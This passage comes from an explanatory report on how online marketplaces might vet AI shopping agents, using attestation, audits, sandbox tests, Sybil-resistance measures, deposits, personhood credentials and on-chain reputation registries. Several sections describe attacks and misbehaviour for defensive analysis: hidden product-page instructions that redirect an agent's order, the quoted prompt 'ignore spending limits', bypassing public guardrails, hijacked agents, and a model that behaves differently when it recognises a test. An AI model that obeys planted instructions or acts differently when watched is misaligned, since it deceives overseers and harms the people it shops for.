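The card schemes are an exception, because Visa and Mastercard make part of the admission decision themselves. A marketplace that accepts every Visa-approved agent lets Visa set most of its admission policy, though the marketplace may still bear the loss if Visa makes a mistake. If it accepts only those agents, it would also shut out honest agents whose operators haven't joined the programme, including those that people run at home.

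The protocols aren't fully settled, either. A2A 1.0 changed the message format in ways that broke older software, and Ghumare reports that the official JavaScript tools took four months to support the new format. AP2 and Verifiable Intent haven't reached version 1.0.

None of the protocols in the table gives the marketplace a record of how this agent or its principal has behaved elsewhere. Even if the accounting firm had falsely disputed ten orders at other shops, its agent could still present a valid card token, a genuine mandate and an approved key.

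## What can be proved about the agent itself

The marketplace may know who runs the toner agent and whom it acts for, and still be dealing with faulty or altered software. Shopper might have removed a spending check to save time, or an attacker might have replaced one of the agent's tools. Attestation is meant to give the marketplace evidence about the agent itself. Its value depends mainly on who vouches for the agent:

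| Who vouches | What the marketplace gets | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Shopper's signed description of its agent | Shopper's honesty |
| Hardware | A processor's signed report of the software it loaded | The chip's maker, and often a cloud company |
| Auditor | A certificate that the product met a standard | The auditor's competence and independence |
| Marketplace | The results of its own test | That the agent will act as it did in the test |

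As with other signed statements, the operator's own description is useful mainly when the marketplace already has reason to trust the operator.

### How remote attestation works

*Remote attestation* lets a computer show a distant party which software it is running. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from all the other software there. Phones use such areas to protect fingerprint data, and cloud companies rent out machines that have them. For the toner agent, the process could work like this:

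1. Shopper loads the agent's software into the protected area of a rented machine.
2. The machine computes a hash of the software as it loads. This hash is the *measurement*.
3. The software generates a private key inside the protected area.
4. The marketplace sends a fresh random number.
5. The machine signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the public key that matches the agent's new private key. Shopper can't extract the key that signs the report.
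6. The marketplace checks the signature with a certificate from the chip's maker or the cloud company, and compares the measurement with an approved value.
7. From then on, it accepts only requests that the agent signs with its new key.

Without the last step, Shopper could keep one approved copy to answer these checks while a different agent did the shopping.

The marketplace can leave the comparison to a specialist verification service. The IETF published a general architecture for remote attestation in January 2023 and a standard format for the signed claims in 2025. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), the formats for passing on a verifier's conclusions are still drafts.

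Operators often want to keep their agents' code secret, which makes it hard to agree on an approved value. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring only a *guardrail*, a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs and can block them. The guardrail's code is public, so anyone can compute its expected measurement. The operator's private agent loads afterwards and runs behind the guardrail. Shopper could use this design to show that a public rule blocks every order above $60, without revealing how its agent chooses toner.

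Jin and colleagues built a version for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and tested it by altering the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed report in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. The check detected every change. Verifying a report took about 5 milliseconds, so nearly all of the overhead falls on the operator.

They also warn against treating the result as proof of safety. One guardrail they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their sample. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can practise getting past it. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the measured program to bypass the guardrail altogether.

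All of this assumes the hardware is sound. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have found several kinds of attack on protected processors. The signed report also covers the machine's firmware and base software, so a marketplace can reject versions with known flaws, but it can't screen out flaws that only the attacker knows about.

### Open models and models behind an interface

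Remote attestation can reveal the most about an agent built on an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download, because the marketplace can compute the hash of the published weights itself and look for it in the report. The measurement can also cover more than the model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes reports on an entire virtual machine, including the software that runs the agent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a system called Omega, in which the measured identity covers the base model, any add-ons that adjust it, and the agent's tools. Other agents can check this identity before they let the agent join a shared task.

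Many agents instead send each request to a model on another company's servers, as Jin and colleagues did with GPT-5.1 in their experiments. The measured program fixes which service the agent calls and can check that it has reached the genuine one. But the report covers only Shopper's machine, not the servers where the model runs.

The model company could attest its own servers, but the marketplace would have no public weights to compare with the measurement. The marketplace could tell that the same model was running as last week, but would have to rely on the company to say which model it was. *The Authorization Type Attestation (ATA) Protocol* (Anokhin, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes a narrower attestation that would cover only whether a company's service runs on verified hardware. The draft excludes weights, model versions and behaviour.

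Testing a model's answers from outside is an unreliable way to identify the model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined whether a customer could detect a provider's secret switch to a cheaper model. They trained classifiers on 10,000 text samples from each of several models and from compressed versions of the same models. The classifiers' accuracy in telling the original from the compressed version was between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. Earlier work had reached about 98% when the models came from different families, so the method can catch a switch to a different family but not one to a compressed version of the same model.

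A provider can also make detection harder by substituting the cheaper model for only some requests, or by recognising well-known test questions and sending those to the real model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test that compares the returned text with what the advertised model was likely to write. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to run the test, so it doesn't work for closed models. The test also has to allow for legitimate differences in settings, which providers seldom document.

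The customers in these studies could send the model any question they liked. The marketplace is in a worse position because it sees only what the toner agent does on its site.

### Tying an audit to a model

Knowing which model is running helps only if someone has examined that model. Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to link the two when the auditor and the model's developer don't trust each other:

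1. The developer sends encrypted weights to a protected machine, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and code. Neither can see the other's material.
2. The machine runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the code. The statement goes into a public log. (ERC-8004's validation registry could hold similar records.)
3. When the model later serves users from a protected machine, that machine compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ.

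This would prevent a developer from passing the audit with one model and deploying another. It would also make it harder to train a model on the answers, because the questions stay secret.

The prototype used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit in memory. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). It produced fewer than two tokens a second, while the GPU produced 202. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses protected GPUs to cost about five times as much as ordinary use. Their three tests covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language, but a marketplace would need tests of how an agent shops.

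The same idea could work for an operator's secret code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that attesting secret code shows that something ran correctly, but not that it has any property the other side cares about. The survey describes a remedy in which a language model inside a protected machine checks the code for weaknesses and back doors and issues a score tied to the code's hash. The marketplace would then rely on the reviewing model to detect a well-hidden back door.

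### The running cost of protection

Protected GPUs are now fast enough for everyday use, though the measured slowdown varies considerably. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that protection reduced the output of an NVIDIA H100 by 4–8%. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger gap on the same type of chip, which produced 17.7% more tokens per second without protection when running one model and 21.1% more when running another.

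Much of the variation comes from software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 chip with well-tuned software, but 30–40% with some standard set-ups. They traced the difference to communication, because protection adds about 12 microseconds to every command the main processor sends to the GPU. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single unit, the slowdown fell to 4%.

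Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and did not measure the overhead of attestation itself. Jin and colleagues did, and found that each report took about a tenth of a second to produce, which is a small delay for a toner order.

### Certificates for agents

An auditor can examine what a hash can't capture, such as whether Shopper keeps proper logs and responds to incidents. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and it changes every quarter. According to Sensiba, an audit firm provisionally accredited for the standard, an auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent then faces thousands of prompts designed to make it misbehave. BSI, the British standards organisation, also audits companies' policies and controls for AIUC-1.

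Certificates are becoming easier to look up. In July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance began letting certified companies show an AIUC-1 mark in its public STAR Registry (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). In October AIUC and the American accountants' body AICPA announced a joint assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

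The scheme has weaknesses. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, and the company seeking a certificate chooses its own auditor. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company also decides which product to submit. Shopper could get its customer-service agent certified and display the mark even though no one had examined its shopping agent.

The registry mark belongs to a company's listing, so it doesn't show that the agent asking for an account is the one the auditor examined. A certificate that included the measurement of the approved software would solve this, because the marketplace could compare it with the agent's hardware report. Even then, the mark is designed for businesses choosing an agent to use, while the marketplace has to decide whether to admit agents that others use. An agent that is safe for its users may work just as well for dishonest ones.

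### Entry tests

The marketplace could also test the agent itself in a *sandbox*, a copy of its site with invented sellers and no real money. It could offer cartridges at $61, hide an instruction in a product description, or cancel an order halfway through, and see how the agent responds. Shopper would have to cooperate by giving the agent a practice task.

Rare faults are hard to find with test orders. An agent that breaks the rules in one order out of 250 has a 67% chance of completing 100 independent test orders without a fault. The marketplace would need about 750 test orders for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault.

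Another weakness is that the sellers are invented. Reid and colleagues recommend shared sandboxes in which several organisations enter their real agents and see the results. Where membership is open and nobody knows who will join, a business has to simulate the other agents, perhaps with copies of its own, so the test depends on the business's guesses about how other companies build their agents. Copies of one agent will also tend to interpret a word such as "delivery" in the same way, so the test could miss misunderstandings that would arise with a stranger's agent. It could also miss bad conduct, such as deceptive bargaining, that appears only when the two sides really want different things.

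Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test alongside a handful of others. Six months later it competes with dozens for scarce slots, and the others have changed their strategies. Reid and colleagues advise updating the sandbox regularly and checking whether an agent has drifted from its earlier behaviour.

### From approved code to acceptable conduct

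A marketplace that admits an agent because its code is approved is relying on an argument like this:

1. The agent is running the approved code.
2. That code behaved acceptably when someone tested it.
3. The agent will meet instructions and information in the marketplace like those in the tests.
4. It will act in the marketplace as it did in the tests.
5. Its conduct will therefore be acceptable.

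Remote attestation supports the first step, and audits and entry tests support the second. The third and fourth are where the argument usually breaks.

An approved model can still be given a harmful instruction. The marketplace can check the operator's standing instructions to the model, the *system prompt*, because they are fixed text. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions before the model runs, and refuses the request if anything differs. This check would stop an operator who had added "ignore spending limits" to the prompt. But each customer's request is new, so there is no approved version to compare it with. A fraudster who plans to dispute the payment afterwards doesn't even need to give a harmful instruction.

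In the second case, an approved agent reads hostile text after it enters. If a product page contained a hidden instruction to send the order to another address, the agent's code and measurement would stay the same, so a new attestation would still pass. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts to plant instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Such instructions can spread from one agent to another.

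*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a different kind of check for agents on supercomputers. Its system, AEGIS, derives limits on behaviour from the agent's authorised job and attests whether the agent's observed actions stay within them. For the toner agent, a change of delivery address would fall outside the job. The check would help in the hostile-text case, but not against the fraudster, whose agent does the job it was given.

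The third case is an agent that behaves differently under test. If the operator swaps in a better-behaved model for the test, the audit scheme of Schnabl and colleagues would expose the swap, because the hashes would differ. If the same model recognises the test and changes its behaviour, the hashes match and attestation can't detect the change. Reid and colleagues explain that more testing can't rule this out, because one example is enough to show that an agent can do something, but showing that it can't would take exhaustive tests of an agent that may be trying to hide the ability.

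One partial remedy is to tell the agent in some runs that it is being tested and in others that it is live and unmonitored, keeping everything else the same. A difference in behaviour would be a warning sign. Such statements usually go in the system prompt, which Shopper controls, so the marketplace would need Shopper's help or would have to put them on its own pages.

Even perfect attestation can have only a modest effect on the admission decision. In the earlier example, 10 of every 1,000 unknown agents were harmful. Suppose five of them run altered software and the other five run approved software for dishonest customers. Attestation would remove the first five, but about 0.5% of the remaining agents would still be harmful, which is above the marketplace's break-even point of 0.4%.

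### Who would be shut out

Strict requirements would also exclude honest agents. Jin and colleagues paid $0.192 an hour for a machine with a protected area, 18.5 times the price of a basic machine that could run the same agent. That is about $140 a month instead of less than $8, which is trivial for a large company but not for someone running a free shopping agent as a hobby. Certification also costs money and takes time. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company may need 5–10 weeks if it already has AI governance in place, which a two-person company probably doesn't.

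Open models are easier to verify than closed ones, but a strict rule could still exclude many of them. Anyone can adjust an open model, and each adjusted version has a new hash. A marketplace with a short list of approved hashes would probably accept a few popular releases and reject thousands of harmless variants. People who run agents at home would have trouble meeting the rule with any model, because the protected GPUs in these studies are data-centre chips.

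The best reply to this objection is that requirements for attestation, like those for IDs, can rise with the value at stake. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, argue that high-stakes autonomous actions need strong cryptographic guarantees, while lower-risk agents can rely on reputation or a financial bond. The marketplace can use its figures to decide where to draw the line. If the accounting firm pays for its $60 order in advance, a harmful agent might cost the marketplace only $20 in staff time. An honest agent earns the marketplace $2, so it breaks even when 9% of agents are harmful and doesn't need to ask for attestation.

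On a $5,000 order on credit, however, if the marketplace earns $40 from an honest buyer and loses the full $5,000 to a harmful one, it breaks even when about 0.8% of buyers are harmful. It should refuse unknown agents if 1% of them are harmful, but could accept those with attestation if only 0.5% of that group were harmful.

Small developers' agents could still make ordinary purchases under such a scale, though their customers might have to place large orders themselves. The marketplace would also need to see how much is at stake. A fraudster could divide a $5,000 order among a hundred agents with different names, so that each order is too small to require attestation.

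## Stopping one party from entering as many agents

A fraudster who divides a large order among a hundred agents is carrying out a *Sybil attack*, in which one party presents many identities as if they were independent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* distinguishes Sybil attacks from impersonation, in which an attacker presents someone else's credentials. A signature check can catch an impersonator, but it doesn't stop a Sybil attack because every identity has its own valid key.

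### Douceur's result

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) studied networks in which strangers' computers store or process data for one another. Such a network might keep copies of a file on five computers in case some fail, but this gives no protection if one machine is behind all five identities. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, one party can always present more than one identity, except under unrealistic conditions.

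The argument starts from the fact that participants see only one another's messages, and one machine can send messages under two names. Without an authority, a participant can either test newcomers itself or rely on others it has already accepted. Both methods fail:

1. Unequal resources. Two identities can show that they are separate only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 50 times that participant's computing power can pass as 50 participants.
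2. Tests at different times. An attacker can pass one test, then use the same machine to pass the next under a new name. It can collect any number of identities this way.
3. Vouching. If a newcomer needs ten accepted participants to vouch for it, an attacker with ten accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes.
4. Uncoordinated vouching. Suppose 1,000 honest participants test newcomers at different times. An attacker with one ordinary machine can show a different name to each group of ten, and will then have ten honest vouchers for each of 100 names.

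To stop one party from entering as many agents, participants would need nearly equal resources, and everyone would have to test all newcomers at the same moment. Each newcomer would also need more participants to vouch for it than there are faulty or dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions impractical in a large system. A marketplace can't meet them, because its customers arrive at all hours and may use anything from an old phone to a data centre.

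The marketplace can't work out how many parties it is dealing with from the agents' messages alone, but it can act as the authority itself or choose one to trust. Some systems rely on an outside authority without making this explicit. Douceur's example is a storage network that derived its identities partly from IP addresses, and so depended on the organisations that allocate them. An unrelated privacy feature proposed for IP addresses would have removed much of that protection.

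### What agents change

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) observe in *Personhood credentials* that running many convincing fake accounts used to take a lot of human work, which limited the scale and quality of such schemes. Copying an agent takes almost no work, and each copy can hold a different conversation. A marketplace that looks for identical messages would miss a thousand agents that each haggle differently. Adler and colleagues give the example of a buyer at an auction site who submits low offers under several names so that the seller underestimates what an item is worth.

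One principal may also have good reasons to run many agents. The accounting firm might use one for toner and another for paper, or send ten to ask ten sellers for quotes at once. A rule of one agent per customer would prevent this without any benefit. The marketplace needs to know how many independent principals are behind the agents.

A platform can have far more agents than owners. In early 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The site had no rate limit, so anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program. The 17,000 are unverified owner accounts, so the number of people may have been smaller. The average doesn't show whether most owners had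 dozens of agents or a few had thousands. Many owners may have meant no harm.

In a marketplace, the share of principals who are harmful can badly understate *p*, the probability that an agent is harmful. Suppose 1,000 principals apply and four of them are fraudsters, so 0.4% of principals are harmful. If each honest principal sends one agent and each fraudster sends 1,000, the marketplace receives 996 honest agents and 4,000 harmful ones, so about 80% of the agents are harmful.

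### The price of a thousand identities

Suppose the marketplace caps the losses each new identity can cause at $20, and registering an identity costs $0.05. A fraudster can register 1,000 identities for $50 and expose the marketplace to $20,000 of losses. If the cap applies to each principal instead, all 1,000 agents share it and the exposure falls to $20.

To apply a limit per principal, the marketplace has to know which agents share one. If it can't find out, it can still make each identity expensive enough that the attack doesn't pay. Mozilla (2026) explains that a rate limit makes sense only if it depends on something scarce that an attacker can't cheaply replicate. The marketplace has several options:

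| Requirement | What is scarce | How an attacker gets more | Who may be shut out | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Money | Pays again | People with little money | Usually payment details |
| Computing puzzle | Processor time | Rents servers | People with slow devices | Nothing about the principal |
| Deposit | Money that can stay locked up | Borrows money | People without spare cash | Usually payment details |
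| Verified legal identity | Official documents | Forges or steals documents, or sets up companies | People without documents | The principal's name |
| Personhood credential | Verified people | Rents or steals credentials | People whom no accepted issuer covers | That a real person is behind the agent |

### Fees and puzzles

If a fraudster can take the full $20 with each identity, an entry fee has to be at least $20 to deter the attack. The accounting firm wouldn't pay that to buy $60 of toner. Adler and colleagues find the same two faults in paid subscriptions, which burden poorer users most and don't stop the most profitable abuse. Small fees work better where each identity gives access to something of little value, such as a free trial worth a few cents.

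The marketplace could also require each agent to solve a puzzle that takes computing time. In the kind Douceur describes, the marketplace sends a random number, and the agent has to find other numbers that, combined with it, produce a hash ending in a certain number of zeros. The agent can find them only by trial and error, while the marketplace can check the answer with a single calculation.

Computational puzzles cost too little to solve to protect a $20 allowance. If an hour of processor time costs $0.05, a ten-second puzzle costs about a hundredth of a cent, and 1,000 identities cost about 14 cents. For each identity to cost $20, the puzzle would have to take 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. Customers also arrive at different times, so an attacker can solve one puzzle after another on the same machine. A short puzzle can slow a flood of registrations, but it won't stop someone who expects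 to make $20 from each.

Many sites ask for an email address or phone number instead. Mozilla calls these "naturally scarce", but Adler and colleagues argue that they aren't scarce enough to show that two users are different people, partly because virtual phone numbers are easy to get. Whether they are scarce enough depends on what the marketplace is protecting. If a phone number costs a fraudster $1, 1,000 identities cost $1,050 including registration. That would be enough to protect free trials worth 50 cents each, but not $20 allowances.

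### How large a deposit should be

A deposit can be much larger than a fee because honest customers get it back. Let *G* be the fraudster's gain from cheating with one identity, *D* the deposit, and *q* the probability that the marketplace detects the cheating and keeps the deposit. If the fraudster keeps the gain either way, the expected profit is

G − q × D

which is negative when

D > G / q.

If the gain is $20 and the marketplace detects half of all cheating, the deposit has to be more than $40. If it detects only 10%, the deposit has to be more than $200. When the marketplace can also take back the gain after detecting the cheating, the fraudster keeps *G* only with probability 1 − q, and the condition becomes

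D > G × (1 − q) / q.

The minimum deposits are then $20 and $180.

This works for any number of identities, and the marketplace doesn't need to know who owns them. With a $40 deposit and 50% detection, a fraudster with 1,000 identities would have to lock up $40,000 to gain $20,000, and would lose $20,000 in deposits on average. Any larger deposit would make the attack unprofitable on average.

The marketplace has to hold each deposit long enough for any fraud to be discovered. If customers can dispute payments for 60 days but deposits are returned after a week, *q* is close to zero. The marketplace also must not let one deposit cover two identities at once.

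The formula uses the fraudster's gain, which may differ from the marketplace's loss. A deposit half as large is enough to deter a thief who can resell a $20 cartridge for only $10, but it may not cover that loss. A competitor who wants to waste the marketplace's time may not care about the money.

Deposits also cost honest customers money. At 5% annual interest, locking up $200 for 60 days costs about $1.64. If the marketplace wrongly keeps 1% of honest customers' deposits, they lose another $2 each on average, for a total of $3.64 on a $60 toner order. A marketplace that is bad at detecting fraud has to ask for larger deposits, so each deposit it wrongly keeps costs an honest customer more. Because the marketplace gains from every deposit it keeps, customers may reasonably want someone else to settle disputes.

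### Verified legal identity

The marketplace could instead check each principal's official documents and apply one limit to each person or company. It would then also know whom to pursue for damages. With the registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose, it could apply the limit without seeing anyone's name, provided the registry gave each principal only one pseudonym per marketplace.

Official documents are harder to get in large numbers than email addresses, but online checks on them are becoming less reliable. Adler and colleagues report that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a driver's licence, and that criminals can buy photos of people holding up their passports. Document checks also shut out people who have no official documents, around 850 million worldwide in 2024 according to Adler and colleagues.

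Companies complicate this further because one person can own many of them. If setting up a company costs $100, nobody will do it to get a $20 allowance, but a fraudster might do it to get $5,000 of credit. Before giving that much credit, the marketplace should find out who owns the company and apply the limit to the owner.

### Personhood credentials

A *personhood credential* shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues require that each issuer give a person only one credential and that the holder use a different pseudonym with each service. Nobody should be able to link these pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer work together. The design relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or forge advanced cryptography, which was true in 2024.

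For the toner agent, such a credential could work as follows:

1. The office manager proves to an issuer that she is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. The issuer might be a government that offers one credential to everyone with a tax number.
2. When her agent opens an account, her phone creates a pseudonym for this marketplace. It also creates a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
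3. The marketplace gives the pseudonym a $20 allowance.
4. If she adds a second agent, it appears under the same pseudonym and shares the allowance.
5. If the marketplace bans her, it will recognise the pseudonym when she tries to open another account.

The issuer can't trace how the holder uses the credential, so the marketplace has nobody to sue if the holder's agent causes a loss. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this. The credential limits losses but doesn't help the marketplace recover them.

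Adler and colleagues prefer a system with several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who counts as a person online, but one person could then get a credential from each issuer. If the marketplace accepts five issuers, one person can have five allowances and expose the marketplace to losses of $100, still far less than $20,000.

A marketplace can also limit spending without a lasting pseudonym. The IETF draft *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) describes anonymous credentials that hold credits. When the holder spends some, the old credential stops working and the holder receives a new one with the remaining balance. The marketplace could arrange for each verified person to receive 20 credits worth $1 each, to share among all their agents.

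As with Cloudflare's planned PACT tokens, full anonymity prevents the marketplace from banning anyone, but the marketplace can still limit each person. Another draft, IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), explains why a limit on the issuer as a whole isn't enough. An issuer may have a great many subscribers, only a few of whom visit a given site, so an overall limit would do little to restrain any one of them.

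Anonymous systems can exclude people too. According to the blog rud.is (2026), PACT would harm legitimate visitors who have no relationship with an issuer, including users of the anonymous browser Tor and programs that archive the web. Personhood credentials would create the same problem if sites required them for ordinary browsing.

### Agents registered to a verified person

A personhood credential can limit how much each person's agents do in total, because they all share one allowance however many copies the person makes. Reid and colleagues propose giving each person at most one root credential and binding every agent to its principal, so that others can see when several agents have the same principal. The credential can't show whether an agent is safe or even which agent it is. One objection is that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to agents, because an agent isn't a person and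 can be copied. Xia and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest attestations from operators or financial collateral instead.

The company World, formerly Worldcoin, already runs a system like this. It verifies people by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb. Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that in March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their identity to agents. The user registers the agent's digital wallet in AgentBook, a program on World's blockchain that links wallets to verified people. According to Browserbase, registration requires an Orb scan.

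The search company Exa uses AgentKit to limit free searches. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes the process:

1. The agent asks for a search, and Exa replies with the usual x402 payment request and a challenge.
2. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet's key.
3. Exa looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds an anonymous ID for the person behind it.
4. Exa checks how many free searches that person's agents have used this month. Each person gets 100, and after that the agents have to pay through x402.

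If one person registers 1,000 agents, they share 100 free searches a month. With a limit per agent, they would have had 100,000.

World also demonstrated AgentKit in an online shop with 500 hats, limited to one per verified person. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. Buyers in four countries claimed all 500 hats, and creating extra agents didn't entitle anyone to more. The demonstration is good evidence that a shop can enforce a per-person limit when agents do the buying, but weak evidence about resistance to fraud, because World ran it and a fraudster has little reason to borrow someone else's identity for a hat.

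AgentKit may also reveal more than Adler and colleagues would allow. In Exa's description, the lookup depends only on the agent's wallet, not on which site makes the request, so two sites would apparently get the same ID for the same person. They could use it to combine their records.

Some people will also refuse an iris scan or have no Orb nearby. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World's April upgrade included sign-in options without biometrics. These could reach more people, but the marketplace would need to know how well they prevent someone from enrolling twice.

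### Rented credentials

A limit per person is enforced by counting credentials, so a fraudster can get around it by paying to use other people's. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts with their own credentials and then hand them over to an AI system. They compare this to paying people a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA. They were predicting such farms and had not measured them, but a market in accounts already exists. They cite an estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

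Agents make it harder to detect people renting out their credentials, because the system is designed to give software the benefits of a person's credential. A lookup in AgentBook shows that a verified person registered the agent, but not that the agent works for that person. Someone paid to register a fraudster's agent takes the same steps as an honest customer registering a shopping agent.

The rental price determines how much protection the credential gives. If renting one costs $5, a fraudster can rent 1,000 for $5,000 and still expose the marketplace to losses of $20,000. The attack is a hundred times as expensive as it was at $0.05 per identity, but it can still make a large profit. The marketplace could reduce the allowance to less than $5, which would be too little for most toner orders, or it could add a deposit. If *R* is the rental price, the attack is unprofitable on average when

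D > (G − R) / q.

With a $20 gain, a $5 price to rent a credential and a 50% chance of detection, the deposit must exceed $30. Without the credential, it would have to exceed $40.

The rental price depends partly on what lenders risk. A ban from the marketplace wouldn't matter to a lender who never shops there. Lenders would risk more if a ban at one site applied everywhere, but using a separate pseudonym at each site prevents sites from sharing bans. Adler and colleagues recommend that credentials expire or that holders regularly verify themselves again. This should work well against theft, but not against lending, because a willing lender can repeat the check whenever the fraudster asks.

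Issuers could also tie credentials to particular devices to make them harder to pass on. rud.is predicts that farming of anonymous tokens will lead to this kind of hardware check. It objects that the check would revive the problems of Web Environment Integrity, an abandoned proposal to let websites check visitors' browsers and devices. Tying credentials to devices also might not stop rentals, because a lender could keep the device and use it to approve the fraudster's agents.

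An attacker can avoid paying for credentials by hijacking other people's agents. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker controlled a minority of the agents in a debate and used them to push the others towards a chosen conclusion. Hijacked agents have real, separate principals, so a limit per principal would treat them as independent. The marketplace could detect the attack only from how the agents behave.

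## Reputation scores and trust graphs

A marketplace that can't establish who is behind an agent could still check how the agent has behaved elsewhere. If an agent had completed 200 orders at other shops without a dispute, the marketplace might admit it without a certificate, a verified name or a deposit. It would need a record that the agent's owner can't fabricate. One kind combines other people's ratings into a score, which should help the marketplace estimate *p*, the probability that the agent is harmful. Another traces how much money or trust known participants have extended to the agent, so that the marketplace can limit the loss.

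Most existing reputation systems rate agents that sell, because the buyer usually pays first and takes the risk. The marketplace could use these ratings when an unknown agent applies to sell toner, and the accounting firm's agent could use them to choose a seller.

### ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for *permissionless registries*, which are lists that anyone can join without approval. According to Singh (2026), authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It went live on 29 January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger of which many computers keep identical copies, so no single company can delete an entry. In their announcement, *ERC-8004*, the proposers say that they want participants to be able to choose agents from other organisations without already trusting them. The standard has three parts:

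- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that shows who owns it. The token points to a registration file, in which the owner lists the agent's name, its services and where to reach them.
- The reputation registry stores reviews. A reviewer gives a number and can add two labels, such as "uptime", and a link to a file with more detail. Reviewers can withdraw a review, but it stays visible, and anyone can reply to it.
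- The validation registry is for independent checks. For example, a validator might run an agent's job again or examine a hardware attestation.

Any blockchain account can review an agent, except the owner's account and those the owner has authorised to manage the agent. The check for self-reviews compares only account addresses, so an owner can open a second account, send it a few cents for fees and use it to praise their own agent.

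Ethereum's registry specification defines no official score. The registry's summary function averages reviews from the accounts the reader names, and the specification warns that including every account invites Sybil attacks. The marketplace operator therefore needs to know which reviewers to trust before using the reviews. The specification does not cover payments, though a review can cite proof of an x402 payment.

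### What the registries contained

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the identity and reputation records on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They did not cover the validation registry, because they found no confirmed deployment of it on any of the three. Their main results were:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
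| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

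Few of the 173,473 registrations led to a usable agent. The study's percentages count every service that a file declares, whether or not it works, although the abstract describes these services as "live". An empty registration isn't evidence of fraud, since some platforms register identities in bulk and pass them on to customers. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 to other addresses. But registration alone gives the marketplace almost no reason to admit an agent.

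The reviews would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest, because an average of their scores has no clear meaning. Some reviewers score from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, even under the same label, and some use the score field to record an agent's revenue in dollars.

The average is also easy to manipulate, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. A single review of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

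The marketplace could ignore scores outside the range from 0 to 100. An attacker who wanted to raise an average of *n* reviews from *m* to a target *t* would then need this many perfect scores, rounded up:

n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

If an agent has ten reviews averaging 85, five perfect scores will raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent needed one perfect score to reach 90, and that between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer. Each review costs only a network fee, so the costs in the table are low.

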